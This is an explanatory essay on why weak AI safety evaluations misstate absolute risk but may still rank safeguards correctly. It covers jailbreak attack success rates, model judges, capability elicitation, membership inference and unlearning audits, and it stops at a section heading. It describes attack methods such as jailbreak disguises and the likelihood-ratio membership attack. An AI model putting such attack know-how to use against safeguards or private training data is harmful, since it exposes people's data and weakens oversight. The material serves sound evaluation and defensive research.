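# When Weak Safety Evaluations Rank Interventions Correctly Despite Wrong Absolute Numbers

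## What a weak evaluation measures and why its ranking matters

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI system does harm, leaks private data or shows a dangerous skill when someone tries to make it do so. Developers run these tests before a release and earlier, while they are deciding how to protect the system. A thorough test needs skilled attackers, time and computing power, so many everyday tests are weaker substitutes. A weak test usually misstates the risk, but it may still rank safety methods correctly, and developers often rely on that ranking.

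Suppose a company wants to release a chat assistant that knows chemistry well. It can afford only a cheap test and one of three safeguards: a filter, which blocks dangerous requests before the model sees them; refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline; or unlearning, which changes the trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned the dangerous material. To test each safeguard, staff take 200 harmful requests, wrap each one in a published jailbreak (a prompt that someone wrote to get round safeguards) and try each once. The assistant gives harmful answers to 4 requests with the filter (a score of 2%), 10 with refusal training (5%) and 18 with unlearning (9%).

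Each safeguard here is an intervention, meaning a safety method that a developer applies to a model or system. The test is a weak evaluation because it uses less attack strength, effort, data or judging accuracy than the threat it stands for. The company should not expect real attackers to fail 98 times in 100 against the filter, but the filter may still be the best of the safeguards tested.

### Better, or good enough?

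The company wants to know which safeguard is better and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A ranking is enough to answer the first question, but the second depends on the size of the risk, which has to be compared with a limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such a limit a risk threshold, and adds that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) uses as a yardstick for AI companies, signatories base their go/no-go decisions on whether they deem the systemic risks acceptable.

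A thermometer that reads ten degrees low can still identify the coldest shelf in a fridge, even though its readings are no guide to whether milk will keep. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes a similar argument about ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Models' absolute error rates on ImageNet transfer poorly to other collections of images, but their order tends to carry over, so reading the scores as a ranking is the more modest and better supported inference. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific requests, applies the same distinction to models used as judges. Agreement among judges about order shows that the ranking holds when the judge changes, but not whether the absolute scores are accurate.

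The analogy with ImageNet is limited because safeguards face attackers who look for their weak spots, while image classifiers tested on ordinary photographs do not. A ranking is also itself an inference, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out. The filter's 2% was lower than unlearning's 9% in the company's test, but saying that the filter is safer makes a claim about attacks nobody has run yet.

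Ranking two systems can also be harder than detecting harm in one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a system gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, 299 prompts give an evaluator a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one. Detecting the difference between a 1% harm rate and a 0.5% rate takes about 3,700 prompts per system for an 80% chance of success. In the company's test, a result of 4 harmful answers against 18 is hard to attribute to chance, but chance could plausibly explain 4 against 10.

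### Attacks, judges and elicitation

Much safety testing takes the form of red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack a model to find its weaknesses. A tester who wants a poison recipe, for example, might ask for it as dialogue in a play. Testers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals that an attack achieves. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that ASR counts goals, because its name suggests that it counts individual attempts. If testers try ten disguises on each of 200 forbidden requests, and at least one disguise works for 30 of the requests, they can report an ASR of 15% even though most of their 2,000 attempts failed.

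The judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, decides what counts as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who asks a model for fake news and gets an obvious joke, a headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza, with a warning that the story is untrue. A rule that checks for refusal phrases finds none and counts the attack as successful. A safety classifier might flag the headline, depending on whether its list of harms includes misinformation. A model judge's verdict can depend on the criteria in its prompt, and a human reader may decide that the joke could not plausibly hurt anyone.

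Tests of dangerous skills depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model to show its full ability. A model that misses a software flaw when asked about it once may find the flaw when it can run the code and try ten times. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes careful prompts and access to external tools among the methods. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), adds fine-tuning (further training on the skill under test) and teams of several agents. It ties the effort to the resources of the attackers the developer has in mind. The EU code also asks for elicitation to match the resources of potential misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues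 that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it states the elicitation used.

### Membership inference

Privacy tests use a different sort of attack called membership inference, which means guessing from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. If a hospital trained a model only on its HIV patients, correctly guessing that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they have HIV. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes the test as a game. The owner trains a model and flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker queries the model and says which it was.

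Two rates describe how well the attacker does. The true positive rate is the share of training records (members) that the attacker labels as members, and the false positive rate is the share of other records (non-members) that it labels as members. An attacker that labels 400 of 1,000 members and 10 of 1,000 non-members as members has a true positive rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 1%.

A membership inference attack exposes nobody if its claims about who was in the training data are often wrong. A model may be very confident about an easy record it wasn't trained on, as Niu and colleagues note, and a careless attacker will mistake that confidence for a sign of membership. An attack that is slightly better than chance on every record can have the same average accuracy as one that is certain about a few people and guesses at the rest, but only the second puts anyone in particular at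 risk. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* for reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or less.

### Why a failed attack shows little

Ten of the company's 200 requests got past refusal training. If the judge was right about those ten, a better attacker who has the same jailbreaks and others can achieve those ten goals and perhaps more. The set of goals that the weak attack achieves, *W*, then lies inside the set that the better attacker can achieve, *S*. The weak attack's 5% score is therefore a lower limit on the better attacker's success rate on these goals.

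The lower limit depends on the judge's accuracy. If six of the ten answers were jokes or nonsense that the judge mistook for real instructions, the limit drops to 2%, and a weak test with such a judge can even overstate the risk. The limit also applies only to these 200 requests, so extending it to others means allowing for sampling error.

The 190 failures are much weaker evidence, since they show only that these particular jailbreaks did not work on one try. Testers cannot try every possible input. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) than particles in the known universe. They conclude that the worst behaviour a tester provokes through a model's inputs is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible. In *AI Companies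 Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) draw the same conclusion about tests on models with their safeguards in place, because jailbreak techniques keep evolving.

Kaur gives a method for calculating how much a failed attack tells us about a system's safety. If an attack campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one, its failure raises the odds that the system is safe ninefold, because failure is nine times as likely against a safe system (90% versus 10%). A weak attack might succeed only 2% of the time against the unsafe system and 1% against the safe one. It would then fail 98% or 99% of the time, so its failure barely changes the odds. Many independent failures together give stronger evidence, but only about that attack. Kaur calculates that if 520 independently drawn prompts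 produce no harmful answers, the harm rate for prompts of that kind is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. The result sets no limit on the harm rate for other kinds of prompts.

The lower-limit reading applies to privacy as well. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record can influence what a training method produces. A number ε sets the strictness, with smaller values stricter, and a second number δ, usually tiny, allows for rare exceptions. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) gives the constraint that the guarantee places on every membership inference attack:

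true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

Auditors use this limit in reverse, inferring a minimum ε from an attack's success. Ignoring δ and sampling error, an attack with a true positive rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 1% implies that e^ε is at least about 40, so ε is at least about 3.7. A weaker attack on the same model, with a true positive rate of 5% at the same false positive rate, would show only that ε is at least about 1.6. Both lower bounds are correct, but an auditor who ran only the weaker attack would have no sign that the model leaks more than the lower bound shows.

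In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound on how badly a model can score on some measure of risk. Testers achieve this only if their elicitation is at least as good as any the model will meet in use. Otherwise, they have only a lower bound. A lower bound is still useful because, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out, protective measures must at least cover the abilities a model has already shown. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) considers current tests not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

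To measure a weak evaluation's error, researchers compare it with a strong evaluation, the best available test. But a strong evaluation may also miss risk. *The Elicitation Game* mentions many cases in which people elicited previously hidden abilities from a model, sometimes long after its release. A weak evaluation that ranks interventions the same way as a strong one therefore agrees with the best current test, but not necessarily with the true ranking.

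### From goals to a score

A score such as 5% reflects more than the model. It also depends on which attackers the testers had in mind, how they chose the prompts, how hard they pushed the model and how they marked its answers, so it can change even when the model doesn't. For this reason, Kaur objects to treating the score as a property of the safeguard. The evaluator makes a series of choices, each of which can take few or many resources.

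| Link in the chain | Jailbreak test | Membership inference test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals or records | Which harmful requests | Whose records | Which tasks |
| Attack or elicitation | Known jailbreaks, or new ones for this safeguard | One decision rule for everyone, or one per record | A bare question, or tools and fine-tuning |
| Route | The user's own message, or a web page the system reads | The model's answer alone, or its confidence as well | The chat window, or the model's internal weights |
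| Attempts | One try per request, or a hundred | One query per record, or many | One try per task, or the best of ten |
| Judge | Word list, classifier, model or person | The auditor's list of true members | Answer key, or expert grading |
| Averaging | Share of all requests, or of the gravest | All records, or the most exposed | All tasks, or the hardest |

Interventions can be compared fairly only if they go through the same evaluation steps. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, a doctor wouldn't call a new treatment better because more patients survive two years on it than survive three years on the old one. For the same reason, a safeguard tested with one attempt per request can't be fairly compared with one tested with a hundred.

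A comparison that uses an identical chain for every candidate can still be unfair, because a shortcut at any link can shift all candidates equally or some more than others. Suppose the company's judge misses half of all harmful answers, whichever safeguard is in place. The true counts are then about 8, 20 and 36 instead of 4, 10 and 18, but the order is the same. Suppose instead that the judge checks for a list of refusal phrases and the filter blocks requests by returning an empty message. The empty message contains no refusal phrase, so the judge counts every successful block as a successful attack. Refusal training produces polite refusals, so the same judge miscounts its results much less. The route an attack takes can also favour a candidate. A filter that reads only the user's message does nothing about a harmful instruction on a web page that the assistant opens, while unlearning acts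 on the model wherever the instruction comes from.

The gap is the strong evaluation's score minus the weak one's for the same intervention. Suppose the weak evaluation gives the filter 2%, refusal training 5% and unlearning 9%. If the strong evaluation gives them 42%, 45% and 49%, every gap is 40 points. The weak evaluation badly underestimated the risk, but the company would still have picked the right safeguard. If the strong scores are instead 60%, 25% and 30%, the gaps are 58, 20 and 21 points, and the filter falls from first place to last. This produces two inversions, or pairs whose order has changed: filter and refusal training, and filter and unlearning. The order depends on how much the gaps differ, not on how large they are. A company that has run only the weak evaluation can't tell these two cases apart, because its scores are the same in both.

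## The condition under which a wrong score keeps the right order

Suppose the company runs both a weak test and a strong one on each of its safeguards. For a safeguard A, let W(A) be the weak score, R(A) the strong score and G(A) = R(A) − W(A) the gap. Higher scores mean more risk. Suppose also, for now, that each test has so many prompts that chance doesn't affect the scores.

If B looks riskier than A on the weak test, W(B) is larger than W(A). Each strong score is the weak score plus the gap, so the difference between the strong scores is:

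R(B) − R(A) = [W(B) − W(A)] − [G(A) − G(B)]

B is still the riskier one if this difference is positive, so the order holds exactly when:

W(B) − W(A) > G(A) − G(B)

The left side is A's lead on the weak test. The right side is how much more risk the weak test missed in A than in B. A stays ahead as long as its lead is bigger than that extra missed risk.

Suppose A scores 10% on the weak test and 50% on the strong one, while B scores 20% and 65%. The weak scores are too low by 40 points for A and 45 points for B. The order still holds because A's 10-point lead on the weak test is greater than A's gap minus B's gap, which is −5 points.

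A third intervention, C, scores 5% on the weak test and 75% on the strong one, a gap of 70 points. On the weak test, C scores 5 points lower than A and 15 points lower than B. But its gap is 30 points larger than A's and 25 points larger than B's, so C goes from the safest of the three to the least safe. A filter could behave like this if its developers built it from the same published jailbreaks that the weak test uses.

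Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025), in *The Amenability Framework*, derive a similar condition for choosing which customers should see an advert. A shop rarely knows how much an advert would change each person's chance of buying, so it ranks people by something easier to estimate, such as their chance of buying without the advert. They treat this score as the true value plus a bias plus random error. The expected accuracy of the ranking then depends on the difference in bias between two people, so a bias that is the same for everyone does not affect it.

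### Distortions that keep the order

If all the gaps are equal, the right side of the condition is zero and any lead on the weak test is enough.

The order also holds if every strong score is the same multiple of its weak score. If a better attack triples every score, then 5%, 10% and 20% become 15%, 30% and 60%. The gaps between the weak and strong scores are 10, 20 and 40 points, and the safeguards that looked riskier have the larger gaps. Unequal gaps can change the order only when the safer-looking candidate has the larger gap.

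Both cases follow a more general rule. If one strictly increasing function turns every candidate's weak score into its strong score, both scores rank the candidates in the same order. For example, a better attack might multiply the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by nine. A weak score of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) then becomes 50% (odds of 1 to 1), 20% becomes 69%, 80% becomes 97% and 90% becomes 99%. The scores rise by different amounts, about 40, 49, 17 and 9 points, but their order stays the same. A judge that makes errors at the same rates for every candidate also changes the scores without changing their order, provided it flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones.

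The function has to be the same for every candidate. No increasing function can turn A's 10% into 50% and C's 5% into 75%, so something about C must interact differently with the weak test. A developer has better grounds to expect a shared distortion when the candidates are of the same kind. If the company compares one filter at three levels of strictness, every prompt that gets past the strictest setting also gets past the others. As long as the model behind the filter is the same, a stricter setting can't do worse against any attack, weak or strong. This guarantee doesn't extend to comparing a filter with an unlearned model.

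### Scores near 0% and 100%

Suppose the company's jailbreaks are so old that all three safeguards block every one. The weak scores are all 0%, while the strong scores are 20%, 40% and 60%. Every gap has the same cause, an outdated attack, but the weak scores no longer rank the safeguards. The same weak score corresponds to three different strong scores, so no function can recover the strong scores from the weak ones. Statisticians call this a floor effect. A ceiling effect is the same problem at the top of the scale. If every model gets full marks on a chemistry quiz, the scores can't be used to rank the models' knowledge of chemistry.

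This matters even when scores are above zero. Suppose two safeguards have true weak rates of 0.5% and 1%. If a strong attack multiplies the odds of success by 99, their strong scores are about 33% and 50%, so a 17-point difference shrinks to half a point on the weak test. The function is strictly increasing, so unlimited prompts would reveal the right order. But with 200 prompts each, the company should expect about one success against the safer safeguard and two against the riskier one. The riskier one has an 18% chance of showing fewer successes and a 21% chance of tying.

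Near the floor, the few remaining successes may also be the hardest cases to judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed 141 responses from four leading models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. About 94% were plainly safe. Most of the variation in scores came from the other 6%, borderline cases in which the model judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate.

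### Counting the pairs that change places

The inversion rate, which is the number of inversions divided by the number of pairs, measures how well two rankings agree. A single number like this is useful when there are more than two or three candidates. The table adds a fourth safeguard, D, to the earlier example.

| Safeguard | Weak score | Strong score | Gap | Place on weak test (1 = safest) | Place on strong test |
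|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5% | 75% | 70 | 1 | 3 |
| A | 10% | 50% | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 20% | 65% | 45 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 30% | 80% | 50 | 4 | 4 |

Four safeguards make six pairs. Two pairs, C with A and C with B, change order, so the inversion rate is 2/6, or 33%.

Researchers more often report Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Here tau is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when half the pairs disagree and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, tau equals 1 minus twice the inversion rate.

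*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) uses tau to check whether a small share of a benchmark's questions, such as 5%, can replace the full set. It also reports the size of the errors in the predicted scores, which tau does not measure.

Tau can be high even when the weak test ranks the wrong safeguard first. Ten safeguards form 45 pairs. If a weak test swaps the two safest and orders every other pair correctly, tau is (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96, but the developer picks the wrong safeguard. If the test ranks the least safe of the ten as the safest and keeps the other nine in the right order, tau is still 0.6. The harm from a wrong pick depends on the gap between the safeguards' strong scores. Choosing C instead of A in the table gives a strong score 25 points worse, while swapping two safeguards that score 50% and 51% makes a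 difference of only one point.

*STRABLE* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for machine learning on tables, therefore analyses the risk of picking the wrong winner separately from tau. Sampling error is much less likely to reverse scores that lie far apart than scores that are close, and the full ranking is right only if even the closest pair is in the right order. So when sampling error is the only problem, finding the best model takes no more data than getting the full ranking right.

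### How chance can reverse an order

Real tests have a limited number of prompts, so a measured weak score is the true weak score plus random sampling error. Chouldechova and colleagues treat bias as a problem of validity and sampling error as a problem of reliability. Either can put interventions in the wrong order, but adding prompts reduces only the sampling error.

The usual measure of sampling error is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited prompts would give. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas for tests of language models. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* independent prompts, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the difference between two independent scores, it is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

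Suppose two safeguards have true rates of 10% and 14% on the weak test, and the company tries each on its own random set of 200 prompts. The standard errors are about 2.1 and 2.5 points, and the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points. The true difference of 4 points is only about 1.2 standard errors, so the scores have roughly an 11% chance of coming out in the wrong order. With 800 prompts each, the standard error halves and the chance falls below 1%.

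Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that the common collections of harmful prompts typically contain 100 to 500, and that some studies use as few as 40 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. They note that small sets are useful because some attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, and that 50 prompts can be enough to show a large effect. But a small set can rank two interventions in the wrong order when their true attack success rates are close.

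*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models with 250 results for each. Of the 21 pairs, 14 differed significantly, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 5% of the time. The other seven pairs have no dependable order. The study did not correct for the number of comparisons, and a 5% cut-off would wrongly flag about one of the 21 pairs even if all the models were equally safe. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, applies a correction to a public comparison of many models and finds that a third of the differences between neighbouring ranks are not significant.

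Error bars can also be too small. Miller's formula for independent prompts understates the error when a test contains groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the groups tripled the standard error. Safety tests can have the same problem. Beyer and colleagues describe a collection in which 20 prompts ask how to use cultural studies for some harmful end, and these provide less information than 20 unrelated prompts would.

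The standard formulas, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), also fail in small tests, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. In the extreme case where a safeguard blocks all 200 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies certainty that the attack never works. Yet an attack that truly succeeds 1% of the time would fail on all 200 prompts in about 13% of tests.

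Such calculations are still uncommon in safety research. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) looked at 40 papers on language model safety and found that only 10% used statistical methods to analyse their attack success rates in more depth.

### Using the same prompts for every candidate

The company can reduce the sampling error without running more tests by testing both safeguards on the same 200 prompts. If one safeguard gets easier prompts than the other, the difference between the prompts looks like a difference between the safeguards.

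Suppose that 13 of the shared prompts succeed against both safeguards, 7 succeed only against the safer one and 15 only against the riskier one. The rates are again 10% and 14%. The 13 prompts that beat both safeguards and the 165 that beat neither add nothing to the difference, so the comparison rests on the 7 and the 15. In Miller's formula for paired scores, the standard error shrinks as the correlation between the two sets of results grows:

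SE(difference)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × correlation × SE(A) × SE(B)

The correlation here is about 0.5, which lowers the standard error from 3.2 to 2.3 points and the chance of a wrong order from 11% to about 4%. With separate sets of prompts, the company would need nearly twice as many prompts to get the same standard error. Testing both safeguards on the same prompts helps less if they tend to fail on different ones, as a filter and an unlearned model might.

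Another source of error is that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this from the error due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired analysis. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang studied only tests with right and wrong answers, so the reductions may differ for safety tests. Averaging ten tries also measures a different kind of risk from counting a goal as achieved if any of the ten works.

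Comparisons of several candidates need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026) reaches this conclusion in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, using six open models that answered the same 1,497 questions.

Even a paired comparison may support only a narrow claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second, which is the one that matters for the company's choice of safeguard.

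### Why more prompts do not cure unequal gaps

Safeguards A and C had true rates of 10% and 5% on the weak evaluation, but 50% and 75% on the strong one. If the company runs the weak evaluation on 200 separate prompts per safeguard, there is about a 3% chance that C will correctly look riskier. With 2,000 prompts each, that chance almost disappears, so the larger test makes the company more certain of the wrong order.

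The weak test may be the better choice for comparing A and B, whose order it preserves. Suppose the company can pay for either 1,000 prompts per safeguard on the weak test or 50 on the strong one. With only 50 prompts, the strong test would put A and B (50% and 65%) in the wrong order about 6% of the time by chance. The weak test (10% and 20%) would almost never do so. For A and C, however, the weak test would nearly always give the wrong order, while the strong test would do so less than 1% of the time.

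A biased score can rank candidates better than an unbiased one if the bias spreads their scores further apart. *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (2022) gives an example in which true effects differ by 3.7 points and random error reverses their order 19% of the time. A biased score that rises with the effect separates the same cases by 10 points, which makes a reversal less likely. A weak attack that leaves scores near the floor makes a reversal more likely because it brings the candidates' scores closer together.

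The choice of judge is another source of error that more prompts won't remove. Messing shows that ordinary 95% confidence intervals contain the true value less often as a test grows, because they narrow around a score that still depends on the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In the AILuminate analysis, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average score. By the gap condition, much of this uncertainty may not affect a ranking, since a judge that is equally strict throughout moves all the scores together. A further 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and that part can change the order. Even across more than 715,000 evaluations of 26 small language models, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that safety rankings shifted substantially with the treatment of ambiguous results.

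Beyer and colleagues describe several problems of this kind. They ran one attack, which searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request, against a single model in several reasonable set-ups. Its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as the template that formats the conversation and the numerical precision of the model. If two research groups test different defences with their own versions of the attack, a 14-point difference may come from the software. Many attacks are also designed to make a model begin its answer with "Sure, here", so a model that usually begins its answers another way can look safer than it is. They call all these problems "noise", as well as small datasets, but adding prompts fixes only the small datasets.

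In one example, Beyer and colleagues examined a report by OpenAI researchers that the company's o1 model was better than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues estimated the public results from a chart. On 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon, o1 responded correctly to 232 and Claude to 222, a difference that was not significant (p ≈ 0.12). They had only the totals, so they could not run a paired test, which might have given a different result. They considered OpenAI's overall findings sound because the researchers had also used larger internal datasets.

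On 313 harmful requests, an automated judge put the failure rates at about 12.5% for o1 and 21.1% for Claude, a highly significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). When people checked the results, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. The judge had overstated the risk for both models, so the gaps are negative, at about −4.5 points for o1 and −11.1 for Claude. The gap condition is met because o1's 8.6-point lead under the judge is larger than the 6.6-point difference between the gaps, so the order holds. But the human check shrinks o1's lead to 2 points, which could easily be due to chance with only 313 requests (p ≈ 0.38).

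## One attack rule for all records: tests of data unlearning

People can ask a company to delete their data, and laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation support such requests. If a model has already trained on the data, the sure way to comply is to retrain it from scratch without those records. That is rarely affordable for a large model: Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4. Most unlearning methods instead adjust the trained model and aim for the result that retraining would have given. They usually come without a guarantee, so researchers check them with membership inference. (Developers also use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge, which calls for different tests.)

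Hayes and colleagues tested the same seven methods with two attacks, one of which needed less compute. That attack made the methods look much safer than they were but ranked them in a similar order. This is the clearest reported case of a weak test that gets the order roughly right.

### The guessing game and the cheap attack

The test is the membership game with one change. Before the coin flip, the company makes the model forget some of its training records (the forget set). The attacker then gets either one of those records or one the model was never trained on. The attacker can query the unlearned model, knows how the company trained it and made it forget, and has access to data of the same kind. If unlearning worked perfectly, a model that forgot a record would behave just like a model never trained on it, and no attacker could do better than 50%. An accuracy of 60% is an advantage of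 10 points over guessing.

A population attack uses one decision rule for all records in this game. Hayes and colleagues' version collects the unlearned model's outputs on half of the forget set and on an equal number of unseen records. It trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart, then measures the classifier's accuracy on the other half. The classifier works much like a single confidence cut-off, labeling records above it as forgotten and the rest as unseen. The attack needs no models other than the one being tested.

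A single confidence cut-off works badly because some records are harder to classify than others. Suppose a model is 97% confident about an easy photo of a dog if it was never trained on the photo, and 99% confident if it was trained on the photo and then unlearned it. For a blurry photo, the figures are 30% and 60%. A cut-off of 98% works for the easy photo but misses the blurry one when the model has unlearned it. A cut-off of 45% works for the blurry photo but wrongly flags the easy one when the model was never trained on it. An attacker with a separate cut-off for each photo gets all four cases right.

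### A separate rule for each record

Per-example attacks fit such a rule to every record. The best known is the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), from Carlini and colleagues' 2021 paper. Hayes and colleagues adapted it to unlearning and call the result U-LiRA. For each record, it works as follows:

1. The tester trains many shadow models, which imitate the model under test, on different random samples of data. Some samples include the record and others don't.
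2. The tester runs the unlearning method on the shadow models that saw the record, so that they forget it. Ordinary LiRA leaves this step out.
3. For each shadow model, the tester notes the confidence *p* in the record's correct label and converts it to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The tester fits one Gaussian (bell curve) to the values from models that forgot the record and another to the values from models that never saw it.
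4. The tester takes the log-odds from the model under test and divides the height of the "forgot" curve at that point by the height of the "never saw" curve. If this likelihood ratio is above 1, the attack says that the record was in the training data.

Suppose the "forgot" curve for one photo is centred at 2, the "never saw" curve is centred at 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The model under test gives log-odds of 1.5, a confidence of about 82%. At that point the "forgot" curve is about 2.7 times as high as the "never saw" curve. Since the coin was fair, the probability that the model once trained on the photo is about 73%.

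This precision requires a lot of computation. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* that preparing U-LiRA for 1,200 records, with 30 unlearned shadow models per record, takes about 270 times as much computation as training one shadow model.

### Seven methods under both attacks

Hayes and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes. They trained 256 ResNet-18 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. For every classifier they drew 40 forget sets of 200 images from a single class, because earlier work had found this the hardest setting for membership inference. That gave 10,240 unlearned models for each unlearning method, before they removed runs that failed the method's own criteria for success. They used half as shadow models and half as targets.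 For each image, U-LiRA could use 128 shadow models that had forgotten it and 128 that had never seen it.

They tuned the settings of each method separately. All seven continue to train the original model in some way:

| Method | What it does to the trained model |
|---|---|
| GradDesc | Trains further on the retained records only |
| NegGrad | Trains the model to do worse on the forget set |
| NegGrad+ | Does both at once |
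| CF-k | Freezes the early layers and trains the rest further on retained records |
| EU-k | Freezes the early layers, resets the rest and retrains them on retained records |
| SPARSITY | Trains further on retained records while pushing many of the model's weights towards zero |
| SCRUB | Moves answers on the forget set away from the original model's, and keeps the others close |

Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with SCRUB or SPARSITY, the two strongest methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. For example, if the population attack scored 54%, U-LiRA would have scored between 58% and 62%.

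The population attack had an advantage because it was trained on labelled outputs of the same model it attacked, while U-LiRA had to rely on shadow models. It was also the best of several population attacks that Hayes and colleagues tried. Even so, it overstated the protection that every method gave. But both attacks ranked the methods similarly, so Hayes and colleagues suggest that an attack that needs less compute may be enough to judge which of two methods is better.

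### Similar, but how similar?

The suggestion rests on one chart. The paper gives no table of each method's accuracy and no rank statistic, and "similar" could still mean that some methods change places in the ranking. Seven methods form 21 pairs, so if two pairs were reversed, Kendall's tau would still be 0.81. Chance is a smaller concern, because each score is an average over thousands of target models. However, those models come from at most 256 originals and share one design and one class of images, so the result is weak evidence about other settings.

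The gap between the two attacks also varied. They scored about the same on the model without unlearning, but U-LiRA scored several points higher than the population attack on SCRUB and SPARSITY. The candidates that looked safer therefore had the larger gaps, which can reverse a ranking. The order held here because SCRUB and SPARSITY scored more than 20 points below the untouched model on the population attack. They were much closer to each other, both between about 50% and 55%. The chart therefore gives the least support for the order of these two, which is the order a company needs to know to pick the best method.

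U-LiRA isn't the strongest attack either. It assumes that the log-odds follow a bell curve, but an unlearning method can produce log-odds that don't. In an artificial example where the distribution had two humps, U-LiRA was correct about 58% of the time, while a version that fits a curve of any shape reached nearly 80%. For one real CIFAR-10 image, the figures were 50.1% and 55.6%. A method that produces odd-shaped distributions could therefore look safe under both U-LiRA and the single-rule attack, and both rankings would be wrong in the same way.

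A per-example attack also needs enough shadow models. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, used only five in a test of membership inference without unlearning. LiRA reached 74% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, while a simpler attack with one cut-off per class reached 82%. Five models are few for fitting curves to single records, which may partly explain LiRA's lower score. A tester who runs LiRA with few shadow models may therefore use more computation than the simpler attack needs and still get a weaker test.

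Even a correct ranking can be of little use. In another experiment, Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 planted ones: 100 random strings, 100 invented private facts (such as Jane Doe's salary) and 100 false or hostile answers. They then tried to remove one group at a time with GradDesc or NegGrad. Both methods failed under U-LiRA, though the population attack again suggested far more success. With GradDesc, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% for the private facts and false answers. For the random strings, it dropped after two passes through the data, then rose again because the model had become so bad at those strings that they stood out. A company would learn from a ranking of the two methods only which one failed less, and the ranking might depend on when each run stopped.

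### SCRUB and SPARSITY change places

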